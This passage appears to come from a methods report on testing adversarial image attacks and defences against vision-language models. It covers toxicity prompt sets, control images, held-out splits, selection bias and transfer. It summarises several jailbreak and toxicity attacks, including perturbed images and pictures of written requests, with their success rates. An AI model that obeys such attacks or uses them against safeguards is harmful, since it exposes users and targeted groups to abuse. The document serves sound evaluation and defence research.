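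Guan, Jin and Wang still used the 1,225 prompts in January 2026, testing VLMs from 2023 in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*. With an unaltered image, 34.2% of InstructBLIP's replies and 9.2% of LLaVA's were toxic on at least one Perspective attribute. With the least altered of their adversarial images, the rates were 55.5% and 61.4%. The attack added 21 percentage points for InstructBLIP and 52 for LLaVA, although the final rates were similar. Part of this gap comes from InstructBLIP's higher baseline, because an attack can't add to the count on prompts that already get a toxic reply.

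Perspective, the scorer, has also changed since 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the full set in 2023, nearly half of the toxic labels disappeared. Some of the 1,225 "challenging" prompts may have qualified only because the old version scored harmless text as toxic. If it overrated text that mentions minorities, a prompt could have qualified by leading all five models to mention one, even if none of them produced abuse.

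Another problem is that the text has been public for years. At least 2.3 million of the web pages that Gehman and colleagues drew on were also in GPT-2's training data, and later models may have been trained on many of them too. A model trained on the original page might reproduce its toxic ending. A developer may also have used the published prompts in safety training, which could make the model's outputs less toxic on those prompts than on new ones. A tester can look for either effect by writing new prompts on the same topics, with similar toxicity scores, and comparing the toxicity rates for the two sets.

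### Whether these prompts still separate models

For language models, there is good evidence that some toxic prompts from the set do. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,200 toxic prompts, picked from the set by the earlier benchmark DecodingTrust, to compare ordinary chat models with versions given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The average toxicity score was 18% for the ordinary models, 31% for versions trained by reinforcement learning and 42% for versions trained to imitate worked solutions. Even when the instructions prohibited toxic content, the models trained on worked solutions scored 41%, compared with 13% for the ordinary ones.

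This doesn't show that the challenging subset would separate the same models, because DecodingTrust selected its prompts differently. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, used the challenging subset, but on models without safety training, which they chose because these are more likely to write toxic text when provoked. The metric can also hide differences between models. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, for example, Mistral 7B had a toxicity probability of 99.5%, so a worse model could score almost no higher.

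None of these studies tested a VLM released in 2026. A team that wants to test one with the subset should first run a small pilot with several models. If every model gives toxic replies to fewer than one prompt in 500, even all 1,225 prompts will yield only two or three toxic replies per model, and the team will need different prompts.

### A grid of images and texts

A VLM test also needs images, and the simplest way to organise them is to pair each of two kinds of image with each of two kinds of text. A toxic image here shows something hateful, violent or otherwise offensive. An adversarial image can look as harmless as a holiday photograph.

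| | Harmless text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | Toxicity without provocation, or from the combination alone | The effect of the words |
| Toxic image | The effect of the picture | Whether words and picture reinforce each other |

*ToViLaG* has material for three of the four cells. It pairs 4,349 toxic images with 10,000 harmless texts, 10,000 harmless images with 9,794 toxic texts, and 5,142 toxic images with 9,869 toxic texts. The researchers used these pairs to retrain models, but they tested captioning models for toxicity with toxic images alone. The texts are captions, so a tester would have to turn them into prompts, perhaps by cutting them in half. The researchers made many of the toxic captions by replacing a few words in harmless ones, so a tester can compare two texts that differ only in those words.

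*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides harmful requests in a similar way. In 49,440 "image-dominant" pairs, the harm is mainly in the picture and the question looks fairly innocent. In 51,000 "text-dominant" pairs, the question is openly harmful and the picture is harmless. Across 11 open models, the average rate of unsafe answers was 47% for text-dominant pairs and 32% for image-dominant ones. These aren't toxicity rates, and only about 12% of the pairs concern hate speech.

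It would be a mistake to conclude that harmful text is more dangerous than harmful images, because the two halves of the benchmark contain different requests. To isolate the effect of the picture, a tester should combine the same texts with both kinds of image. Write $R_{vt}$ for the toxicity rate in each cell, where v is 1 if the image is toxic and t is 1 if the text is toxic. The interaction is

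$$I = R_{11}-R_{10}-R_{01}+R_{00}$$

Suppose the toxicity rate is 2% when the text and image are both harmless, 6% when only the image is toxic, 20% when only the text is toxic, and 35% when both are toxic. The toxic image adds 4 points to the rate with harmless text and 15 points with toxic text, so the interaction is the difference, 11 points.

Images that contain writing need their own category, because a slogan on a placard is text that reaches the model through the vision encoder. Within the image-dominant half, Shi and colleagues found average rates of 21% for pictures without added words, 35% for images of words and 40% for images that combined pictures and words. A test that mixed these categories could not show whether a model had responded to the scene or to the writing.

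Most pairs in the harmless–harmless cell should be harmless in combination too, since they show how often the model is toxic without provocation. But the cell also includes pairs in which the photograph and sentence are offensive only together, as with the caption about the zoo gate. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate benchmark, SIUO, for pairs whose image and text are each safe but can produce unsafe output together. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) looked for such pairs by giving each question to a language model without the picture and discarding the question if it proved unsafe on its own.

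Changing one detail of an image-text pair can show whether the model understands the combination. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) made 2,452 variants of 1,181 scenes with text by changing the evidence that made a case safe or dangerous. When the change made a dangerous case safe, the 11 VLMs they tested adjusted correctly in only 30% to 58% of cases. A toxicity test could do the same with the zoo caption by replacing the family in the photograph with a zebra.

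### Control images

A team testing an adversarial image needs to know how the model would have responded with other images or with no image. The rates in this table are invented for one set of prompts.

| Image | Rival explanation it tests | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The prompts alone cause the toxicity | 5% |
| Blank | Any image input causes it | 8% |
| Ordinary photograph | Any picture with content causes it | 10% |
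| Same photograph with random noise | Any equally strong disturbance causes it | 12% |
| Adversarial image | | 45% |

In this example, noise of the same strength accounts for at most a small part of the effect, and the attack raises the toxicity rate 33 points above the rate with noise. If the noisy photograph had reached 40%, the attack would be little more effective than random noise.

Shi and colleagues found further evidence that a control without an image isn't enough. They gave three VLMs the openly harmful questions in English and Chinese. The average rate of unsafe answers was 19% without an image, 34% with an image of noise and 44% with a related harmless picture. One model, InternVL3.5, gave unsafe answers slightly more often with noise (51%) than with the related picture (49%).

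Some of the increase may simply come from how the questions were worded. The researchers wrote them to go with pictures, so a question about "the arrangement in the image" makes less sense without one. A model that replies that it can't see anything gives a safe answer without recognising the harm. Prompts for this comparison should make sense with or without a picture.

A blank image should have the same dimensions as the adversarial one, so that it usually produces the same number of visual tokens. If the attacker altered a photograph, the ordinary photograph should be the unaltered original, because a different photograph would also differ in what it shows. A few other photographs are also worth testing, including the kind of images people actually share. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that VLMs gave more harmful answers and refused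 less often when instructions came with real memes than when the same instructions came without an image.

The noise control is easy to get wrong because two alterations with the same limit can differ in strength. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. Suppose an attack may change each value by up to 16 and changes most of them by the full 16. Random noise spread evenly between −16 and 16 changes each value by only about 8 on average, so it is weaker. A fairer control shuffles the attack's changes to random positions and adds them to the original photograph, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. Shi and colleagues used a plain noise image, which was enough for their question but wouldn't be a matched control for an attack.

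Testers should also report a separate toxicity rate for each type of control image. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) evaluates a defence separately on noise, blank, natural and computer-generated images. Averaging the rates into one "benign" rate would hide any difference between blank images and photographs.

### Topics and languages

The prompts should cover the kinds of toxicity the team wants to draw conclusions about, with enough prompts on each topic to report its rate separately. If 80% of the prompts concern religion, the overall rate mostly reflects outputs about religion. Each topic also needs harmless prompts that resemble the toxic ones, such as a factual question about a mosque. XSTest, a benchmark that *SafeRI* (2026) uses, tests refusals in a similar way, with 250 safe prompts that look like unsafe requests and 200 unsafe prompts.

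People from the affected communities should help the team choose topics and label examples, because neither a standard list nor an automatic scorer is likely to cover what they find demeaning. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) tested whether models could detect harms that particular communities had defined. Most of the models, including some previously trained on general harms, detected none of them, even when the prompt included the communities' guidelines.

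RealToxicityPrompts is entirely in English. Lingua-SafetyBench covers ten languages by translating English items, so its 100,440 pairs are far from independent. Judging by the counts, they come from 5,100 text-dominant items and 1,648 image-dominant scenes, or about 6,750 distinct items, with each scene in three image formats and everything in ten languages. Translations make it easier to compare languages because the content stays the same, but they can miss insults that exist only in Finnish or Arabic. A multilingual test should therefore include some prompts written by native speakers or taken from native web text. PolygloToxicityPrompts, which *Projecting Out the Malice* uses, has 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages.

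A lower toxicity rate in another language doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer in it. On image-dominant pairs, Shi and colleagues found that 34% of answers were unsafe in English and Chinese, compared with 32% in the other eight languages. They suggest that models understood the pictures less well in those eight languages. In one example, a model misread an Arabic image and gave an answer that was safe only because it was off topic. Testers should count such replies separately from refusals.

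### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicate prompts give one idea too much weight. Suppose 30 of the 100 prompts in a set are rewordings of one joke. If a model is toxic on all 30 and on 7 of the other 70, its toxicity rate is 37%. With only one version of the joke, the rate would be 8 out of 71, or about 11%.

Gehman and colleagues used a method for finding near-duplicate web pages that also works on prompts, with one adjustment. It breaks each text into overlapping strings of five characters and compares the two sets of strings, A and B:

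$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

They treated two pages as near-duplicates if J was at least 0.9. That threshold is too strict for short prompts. If "man" becomes "woman" in "The man at the front of the queue turned round and said", the two versions share 46 strings out of 56, so J is only 0.82. A team should use a lower threshold, perhaps 0.6, and read the pairs it flags. This will still miss rewordings with few characters in common and resized or cropped copies of the same photograph, so someone also has to look through the whole set.

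Some near-duplicates are deliberate. The "man" and "woman" versions let the team test whether the model treats them differently, and translations serve a similar purpose. The team should keep each family of variants together and count it as one item. *VSCBench* (2025) has 3,600 pairs that look or read alike but differ in safety, and random sampling could easily separate an item from its counterpart.

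### Documenting harmful material

A paper can explain how a team chose its prompts without reproducing them. It should give the number of items in each category, their sources and languages, the selection rules, and how many items the team rejected and why. The prompts and images can stay in a restricted archive with an identifier for each item. Any examples in the paper can be mild ones or descriptions, such as "an insult aimed at a religious group".

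Shi and colleagues release their data only to people who verify their identity, explain what they want it for and sign an agreement to use it for safety research. The release contains no model replies. Restricting access also makes the prompts less likely to end up in training data. But it makes results harder to check, so other researchers need a realistic way to get access, including to the replies and their scores.

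### A small attack set

Suppose a team wants an attack set small enough for two people to read in full. It chooses six categories: religious abuse, ethnic abuse, abuse based on sexuality, abuse based on disability, insults to an individual, and threats. It collects 40 prompt families in each category, half harmless and half toxic, for a total of 240 families.

| Source of the prompts | Harmless | Toxic | Total |
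|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| New, written in English | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| New, written in Spanish by native speakers | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 240 |

The prompts from RealToxicityPrompts allow a rough comparison with older work. Comparing results on these and the new English prompts helps to show whether models behave differently on text they may have seen before. Shi and colleagues rejected 31% of their candidates, so the team should start with about 350 candidates. Two people independently decide whether each text and image is toxic, and a third settles disagreements.

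For the grid, the team chooses five harmless and five toxic images per category, for a total of 60. Two of the five toxic images in each category contain text. The team pairs each prompt with one harmless image and one toxic image from its category, which gives 480 inputs, 120 in each cell.

For the attack, the team runs all 240 prompts under the five conditions in the table of controls, which adds 1,200 inputs. With five continuations for each of the 1,680 inputs, there are 8,400 texts to score. These totals cover the whole set, but the team divides the families into construction, selection and held-out sets before it builds any attack, so the final comparison will have fewer than 240 prompts.

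## Testing an attack on prompts it was not built on

An adversarial image may cause a model to give toxic replies to the prompts used to build the image but to few others, so a team holds some prompts back to test it on.

### Why the construction rate is too high

The argument for a held-out set has four premises:

1. The team keeps an attack because it does well on the construction set.
2. An attack's rate on a limited set of prompts depends partly on quirks of those prompts, such as a name or a turn of phrase.
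3. Keeping the attack with the highest rate favours attacks that happen to suit those quirks, so the rate overstates how well the attack does on new prompts.
4. The held-out prompts are a random sample from the same source, and the team hasn't used them, so their quirks are as likely to hurt the attack as to help it.

If all four are true, the construction rate is too high on average, and the held-out rate is right on average for the whole source.

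The third premise follows from the first two, and the proof is short. Let $R(a)$ be the rate that attack a would have on every prompt from the source, and let $\hat R_C(a)$ be its rate on the construction set C. Call the attack with the highest rate on C $A$, and the attack with the highest rate on the whole source $a^*$. Averaging over random choices of C gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_C(A)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_C(a^*)\big]\;=\;R(a^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(A)\big]$$

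The first step holds because no attack does better than $A$ on C. The equality holds because $a^*$ doesn't depend on which prompts ended up in C. The last step holds because no attack does better than $a^*$ on the whole source.

Real attacks don't fit the first premise exactly. For instance, Qi and colleagues made their images to raise the probability of certain sentences, without counting toxic replies. The construction rate for such an attack will usually be too high, but it isn't certain to be. The case for trusting the held-out rate still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the team made the attack.

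The argument doesn't cover prompts from other sources. If an image gets toxic continuations from 45% of held-out half-sentences from web pages, its rate on questions about holiday photographs could be 60% or 2%, and testing more half-sentences wouldn't show which. The held-out rate also describes only one image, and running the same method again would produce a different image with a different rate.

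### Four degrees of novelty

A prompt can be new in more than one way. Suppose a team makes an image using unfinished sentences about religion from web pages, including "The woman in the headscarf sat down and the driver said".

| What is new | Example of a test prompt | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Once the woman in the headscarf was seated, the driver said" | The attack doesn't need the exact words |
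| The prompt | Another half-sentence about religion from the same pages | The attack works across the source |
| The topic | A half-sentence about a passenger in a wheelchair | The attack affects more than abuse about religion |
| The kind of task | A request for a guide to emptying a pensioner's bank account | The attack affects more than the model's language |

The order in the table is only a rough guide to difficulty. For example, an attack could work on English prompts about a new topic but fail on a Spanish translation of a prompt it was built on.

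Researchers often call an attack "universal" without saying which of these they mean. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes universal triggers as ones that "generalize across prompts, tasks, or inputs". Because of the "or", this description covers both an attack that works only on new prompts from one source and one that works on every kind of task.

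### Keeping near-copies on one side

A random split can leave near-copies of construction prompts in the held-out set. MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, pairs each of its 1,680 questions with three images, for a total of 5,040 pairs. Suppose a team puts a random 60% of the pairs in its construction set. For any held-out pair, the chance that both of its siblings stayed out of the construction set is about 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The other 84% of the held-out pairs share a question with something the team used to build the attack. In general, if every item has v variants and a share c of all items goes into the construction set, the proportion of held-out items with a sibling there is about

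$$1-(1-c)^{v-1}$$

Lingua-SafetyBench has 30 variants of each image scene, so after a random split, almost every held-out item would have another variant of the same scene in the set used to build the attack.

Holding prompts out can lose most of its benefit if many of the held-out prompts are near-copies of those the attack was built on. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of near-copies and 40% of new prompts. If 84% of the held-out prompts are near-copies, the attack succeeds on about 74% of the held-out set, and a reader would mistake that for its success rate on new prompts.

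Splitting by whole families, as the team with 240 prompt families does, prevents this if the team has recognised every family. Splitting by topic or source is safer because it also keeps together copies that nobody noticed. A reworded joke about disability stays on the same side as the original if the team splits by topic, and two halves of a quarrel from one web page stay together if it splits by website. A few copies will still end up on opposite sides, for example when two websites quote the same remark, so the team should also run its near-duplicate search between the two sides.

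A split by topic measures the attack's success on topics that weren't used to develop it, and this rate will probably be lower than the rate from a split by family. A team can measure both by reserving one topic completely. With six topics of 40 families each, it could set aside all 40 on disability and divide the other 200 into 120 for construction, 40 for selection and 40 for the final test. It would then report one rate for new prompts on familiar topics and another for a new topic. Disability might be an unusually easy or hard topic, so it's better still to repeat the test with each topic left out in turn, but that means building six attacks.

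A split by source works the same way. The team could build the attack on its own English prompts and test it on those from RealToxicityPrompts. If the toxicity rate falls sharply, the attack may have depended on the habits of the few people who wrote the team's prompts.

### An attack built on 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues built their attacks on 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They made four adversarial images for MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023. Three were versions of a panda photograph in which no pixel value changed by more than 16, 32 and 64 steps out of 255, respectively. The fourth had no such limit. They also used the same sentences to make an attack with a string of words in place of the image.

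For the first test, the researchers wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories. Two of these, abuse of particular groups and hostility to humanity, fit the theme of the 66 sentences, while disinformation and violence or crime fall outside it. The researchers drew ten replies to each instruction and judged by hand whether the model had produced the harmful content. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

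| Attack | Identity attack | Hostility to humanity | Disinformation | Violence or crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary image) | 26.2 | 20.0 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Image, limit 16 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 80.0 |
| Image, limit 32 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| Image, limit 64 | 77.7 | 53.3 | 84.4 | 81.3 |
| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 63.3 | 91.1 | 84.0 |
| Text version | 58.5 | 26.7 | 68.9 | 24.0 |

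The percentages are consistent with category sizes of 13, 3, 9 and 15 instructions respectively. With the categories weighted by those sizes, the image with no limit raised the harmful share by about 51 points inside the theme (from 25% to 76%) and by about 37 points outside it (from 50% to 87%). For the other three images, the increase was also larger inside the theme, by 12 to 15 points.

The model already gave harmful replies to half of the instructions outside the theme, which left less room for an increase there, so the images do not necessarily work better on their own theme. As a share of the replies that were harmless before, the rise was about 67% inside the theme and 74% outside. For the other three images, the two figures are within about five points of each other. On this measure, the images generalised to new topics almost completely, at least on these 24 instructions.

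Qi and colleagues also saw outputs that abused groups the 66 sentences didn't mention, including Jews, Muslims and people with disabilities. Some of the instructions asked for practical guides to crimes such as arson, so the test covered a new kind of task as well as new topics. In a separate automated test, the attack generalized similarly to 1,000 more harmful prompts.

The text version was built from the same sentences, but it roughly halved the rate for violence or crime, from 50% to 24%. An attack built from a narrow set of sentences can therefore generalise to some topics and not to others, and only testing each topic will show which.

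For the second test, the researchers paired each attack with the 1,225 "challenging" prompts, which Gehman and colleagues had selected because they led several older language models to produce toxic text. They scored the continuations with Perspective, counted those that scored above 0.5 and averaged three runs. The table again gives percentages.

| Attack | Any attribute | Toxicity | Identity attack | Profanity | Severe toxicity | Threat | Sexually explicit |
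|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 30.5 | 2.7 | 25.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Image, limit 16 | 53.6 | 48.6 | 8.4 | 36.6 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| Image, limit 32 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 14.6 | 39.5 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14.9 |
| Image, limit 64 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 15.9 | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Image, no limit | 66.0 | 61.7 | 17.4 | 43.3 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| Text version | 54.8 | 49.6 | 7.0 | 40.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 14.9 |

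The theme does seem to matter here. Identity attacks became three to six times as common and threats two to three and a half times, while sexually explicit text, which is furthest from the theme, rose by less than half. Apart from the general toxicity score, profanity rose most in percentage points, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation because Perspective can flag one abusive sentence as both profanity and an identity attack. Detoxify gave lower rates (29.1% without an attack and 46.4% to 61.4% with the images) but ranked the images in the same order.

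Qi and colleagues' construction set contained only sentences for the model to write, so none of the prompts in either test had been used to build the images, and none of these figures is a construction rate. The results can therefore show that the attack generalises, but not how much less successful it is on new material than on the material used to build it.

### Picking the best version on the test prompts

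New prompts lose their value if the team uses them to choose between versions of an attack. In their summary, Qi and colleagues quote the increase from the strongest image for each category. The increases for violence and for hostility to humanity come from the image with a limit of 32, and the other two come from the image with no limit. The image with no limit raised hostility to humanity by 43 points, 10 fewer than the quoted figure. That category has three instructions, so the 10-point difference is three replies out of 30.

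Suppose five images each have a true rate of 50%, and a team tests them on 20 prompts. If the errors in their measured rates are independent, the highest-scoring image will score about 63% on average, although it is no better than the others. With 40 prompts it will score about 59%, and with 1,225 just under 52%.

Those are averages, and a team may also want to know how bad the error could reasonably get. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a limit. Suppose n prompts are independent draws from a source, and each contributes a value between 0 and 1. The chance that an attack's measured rate is more than ε away from its true rate is then at most

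$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With m versions, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most m times this expression. Setting the sum equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

$$2m\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}=\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With five versions, ln(2m/δ) is ln 200, or about 5.3. On 1,225 prompts, ε is about 4.7 percentage points, and on 40 prompts it is about 26. Since the limit covers all five versions at once, it covers whichever one the team picks.

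| Versions tested | Largest error on 1,225 prompts | Largest error on 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 21 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 5.8 points | 32 points |

Most of the error on 40 prompts would remain even if only one version had been tested, so the small number of prompts is a bigger problem than the choice among five. For the 1,225 prompts, the bound rules out selection as an explanation of the main result. The best image beat the ordinary one by 32.4 points, and the difference would still be 23 points if both rates were off by 4.7 points in opposite directions. But the bound is too loose to show whether the image with a limit of 64 (67.2%) is really better than the one with no limit (66.0%).

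In this bound, n is the number of independent prompts, so near-copies and repeated replies to one prompt don't count. Qi and colleagues judged 400 replies per attack in their first test, but using 400 as n would give an error of 8 points instead of 26. The bound also requires the team to have made all m versions without looking at the test results. If it designs the sixth image in response to how the first five did, it is effectively choosing from many more than six candidates.

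The remedy is to choose the version on a separate set of prompts, which brings m down to 1 in the final test but leaves fewer prompts for it. Splitting 1,225 prompts in half leaves 612 for the final test and an error of up to 5.5 points, worse than the 4.7 points for choosing and reporting on the full set. With 225 prompts for selection and 1,000 for the final test, the error is at most 4.3 points. A team that can't spare any prompts can instead publish the results for every version, as Qi and colleagues did in their main tables, so that readers can account for the selection.

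Selection can also happen across a whole field. Guan and colleagues tested their attack on the same 1,225 prompts and in the same four instruction categories. They reported the success rates of their unlimited image next to those of Qi and colleagues, and their rates ranged from 4 points lower to 1.5 points higher. If a hundred research groups try attacks on these prompts and people remember the most successful, the bound is closer to 6 points than 4, and it is even larger when groups design attacks after reading one another's results. Only new prompts, kept private until the attack is final, reliably protect against this selection.

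### The same rule for defences

The construction set of a defence is the data its developers used to train or calibrate it, and its selection set is whatever they used to choose its settings. *SGM* describes a defence that weakens the neurons in a VLM whose activity best separates toxic from harmless material. To find these neurons, the researchers used 4,326 samples, half toxic and half harmless. The images came from two safety datasets, MM-SafetyBench and BeaverTails-V.

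A test of the defence used 313 other examples from MM-SafetyBench, covering the same 13 scenarios. A procedure using GPT-4 judged whether replies from the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B were harmful. With the defence, the harmful share fell from 46% to 3% for generated pictures and from 44% to 6% for generated pictures that also contained slogans. The average fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. When three human judges rated the replies, the share fell from 48% to 5%. These rates measure harmfulness, which is broader than toxicity because the scenarios include fraud and financial advice. Refusals were below 1% with and without the defence, so they don't explain the improvement.

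The 313 examples come from the same source as the construction data, though the paper describes the two sets as strictly disjoint. That excludes shared items, but it may not exclude shared questions, because each question has three images. The construction samples were built from 1,180 MM-SafetyBench images. If those were picked at random from the 5,040 question-image pairs, about 41% of the remaining pairs would share a question with one of them. The researchers also used the same kind of template, which asks for an abusive description of the picture, both to generate toxic construction samples and to test the defence under provocation. Those tests therefore provide little evidence of how the defence would handle other ways of asking. *SGM* calls for tests on other benchmarks, attacks and types of data.

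The choice of settings is less of a concern because the researchers fixed the defence's main threshold at chance level instead of tuning it, and varied it only in a separate experiment.

*SGM* also reports results for a defence calibrated on text alone. On the 313 image examples, its harmful rate was the same 6%, but 161 of its replies were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for the version calibrated on images and text. A defence can therefore keep its harmful rate low on a new kind of input while making the model much less useful, so a held-out test should measure both harmfulness and usefulness.

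Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, kept a separate selection set for their defence, ASTRA. They used 16 adversarial images to build the defence, 25 images and 50 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to choose its settings for toxicity, and another 30 images and 100 prompts for the final test. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows their data preparation, with 16 images for construction and 30 for testing. However, ASTRA also relies on an average that the researchers computed from "a large number of test data". If this data included the final test prompts, ASTRA wasn't tested on entirely new prompts.

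Wang and colleagues also tested ASTRA on requests for harmful help, with increasingly unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the defence.

| Attack | Qwen2-VL | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images like those used for construction | 67% → 6% | 45% → 9% |
| Altered images in other styles, such as sketches and stripes | 75% → 22% | 71% → 5% |
| Pictures of written requests | 39% → 34% | 44% → 11% |

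On MiniGPT-4 the defence generalised well to all three. On Qwen2-VL it barely worked against pictures of written requests, which nobody could have predicted from the first row. It also did badly on Qwen2-VL when the attackers knew about it. When the researchers built new images against the defended model, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 58%, close to the 67% without the defence. Testing on new prompts can't replace that test, because the attacks in an ordinary held-out set were not designed to beat the defence.

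*SafeRI* (2026) shows how selection can affect a defence's results. The method monitors a reply as the model writes it and switches on a corrective component when the reply seems about to become unsafe. The researchers trained it on SPA-VL, a collection of image–question pairs, and tested it on a held-out part of SPA-VL and on four other benchmarks. On Qwen3.5-9B, the safety score rose by 3.8 points on the held-out part and changed by 4.6, 3.4, 0 and −0.2 points on the other benchmarks, which is some evidence that the defence works beyond the source it was trained on. The zero and the slight fall came from benchmarks on which the model already scored 90.5 and 99.6.

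The researchers chose the defence's settings using benchmarks that they also used for the main results. They tried five thresholds for switching on the correction and kept 0.8, which did best on a mixture of four of the five safety benchmarks and one test of general ability. They also tried three lengths for the correction, which gave average safety scores of 88.84, 88.88 and 86.54. The undefended model scored 86.56, so the third length gave no improvement. They kept the second, which also preserved general ability best.

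The published gain is 2.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the model used to choose the settings, and 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2 points for the other three models. We would expect this difference if the settings partly fit the quirks of Qwen3.5-9B on these benchmarks, although the models differ in other ways too. Choosing the settings on part of SPA-VL and using the five benchmarks only for the final test would have avoided this doubt.

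Choosing a defence's settings separately for each attack can make it look better than it is. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it up, at three noise levels. Taking the best level for each of the four adversarial images gives an average "any attribute" rate of 32.8%, slightly below the 34.8% for the ordinary image. Using the same level for all four gives an average of 35.0%, 38.6% or 40.6%, depending on the level. Only these single-level averages are realistic, because a defender doesn't know which image is coming.

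### Construction and held-out rates side by side

VLM studies seldom report enough data to calculate the gap between the two rates. *SGM*, *SafeRI* and the ASTRA study give their main results on test data alone. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, although their evaluation is otherwise one of the most informative. They built an adversarial image, UltraBreak, on five harmful requests per topic from the SafeBench benchmark, then tested it on 315 other SafeBench requests and on two more benchmarks, AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench. A language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request, so the success rates measure harmful assistance. All the attacks in the table target Qwen2-VL, the model they were built for.

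| Attack | SafeBench, held-out requests | AdvBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 0.4% | 26.2% |
| UltraBreak | 81.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| UltraBreak without one of its components | 89.8% | 63.3% | not given |
| UMK, an earlier attack | 97.8% | 70.0% | 54.8% |
| The method of Qi and colleagues | 1.0% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The choice of held-out set changes which attack looks best. On new requests from SafeBench, the source used to build the attacks, UMK beats UltraBreak by 16 points, and a reduced version of UltraBreak beats the full version by 8. On AdvBench, the full version beats both. A team that tested only on SafeBench would get unbiased rates but still pick an attack that does worse on AdvBench.

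UltraBreak's success rate is 9 points lower on AdvBench than on SafeBench, but the attack generalises better than that drop suggests. When Cui and colleagues removed the image, the text alone succeeded 15.9% of the time on SafeBench and 10.2% on AdvBench. The image therefore added about 66 points on SafeBench and 63 on AdvBench. The lower rate on MM-SafetyBench is harder to interpret because that benchmark includes legal, financial and health advice. Cui and colleagues dropped these three topics from SafeBench because models may differ on whether such answers are harmful.

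The last row is surprising given the results on MiniGPT-4. Cui and colleagues say they followed the original protocol with derogatory sentences, and the resulting image made Qwen2-VL less likely to fulfil harmful requests than it was with no attack. Perhaps the image made the model abusive or incoherent instead of helpful, which a toxicity test might have shown. The result also comes from a rerun by researchers with a competing method. Still, it suggests that how well an image built on derogatory sentences works on a new kind of task may depend heavily on the model.

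The closest thing to a construction rate comes from the tests of ASTRA. For the adversarial images in unfamiliar styles, Wang and colleagues built the attacks with 55 requests and tested them on the same 55. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 69% on LLaVA-1.5 and 75% on Qwen2-VL. In the main test, which used other requests, the rates at the same pixel limit were 45%, 52% and 67%. The differences can't be attributed entirely to familiar prompts, since the images and the sources of the requests also differed, but they give an idea of how much a construction rate might overstate an attack's success.

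A clean comparison would take almost no extra work, because a team that builds an attack already has the construction prompts and only needs to score the replies. The gap between the two toxicity rates would also help the team improve its next attack. An attack with a rate of 85% on the construction set and 45% on the held-out set is probably overfitted, and building it on more varied prompts may help. An attack with rates of 50% and 45% is unlikely to gain much from more varied prompts, because it is weak even on the ones it was built on.

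## Testing an attack on models it was not built on

An adversarial image that works on new prompts may still have no effect on a different model. This matters most for commercial models. Outsiders usually can't inspect them, so an attacker has to build the image on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one.

### Universality and transfer

Universality is how well one attack works across many prompts on the same model, while transfer is how well it works on a model that was not used to build it. A team builds the attack on the source model and tests it on the target model.

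| | Source model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Construction prompts | The attack works where the team built it | Transfer, perhaps only with familiar prompts |
| Held-out prompts | Universality | Universality and transfer together |

The team from the earlier example has results only for the left column. With the team's image, the first model produced toxic continuations for 85% of the construction prompts and 45% of the held-out ones. On a second model, the image might work just as well, or no better than an ordinary photograph. Running more held-out prompts on the first model would make the 45% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show how well the image works on the second. Similarly, an attack that works on ten new models with one prompt might fail on all ten with another.

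An attack can work for many requests without transferring to other models, or the reverse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, made images that got their source models to fulfil a wide range of harmful requests but had little or no effect on most other models. Cui and colleagues tried a set of pictures of written requests, which weren't built on any particular model, on five open models, and the average share of fulfilled requests rose from 41% to 67%. But each picture contained one request, so a new request needed a new picture.

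If an attack succeeds with new prompts on a new model, that single test can show that it transfers to both. If it fails, the tester can't tell whether the prompts or the model made the difference without results for the new prompts on the original model and the original prompts on both models.

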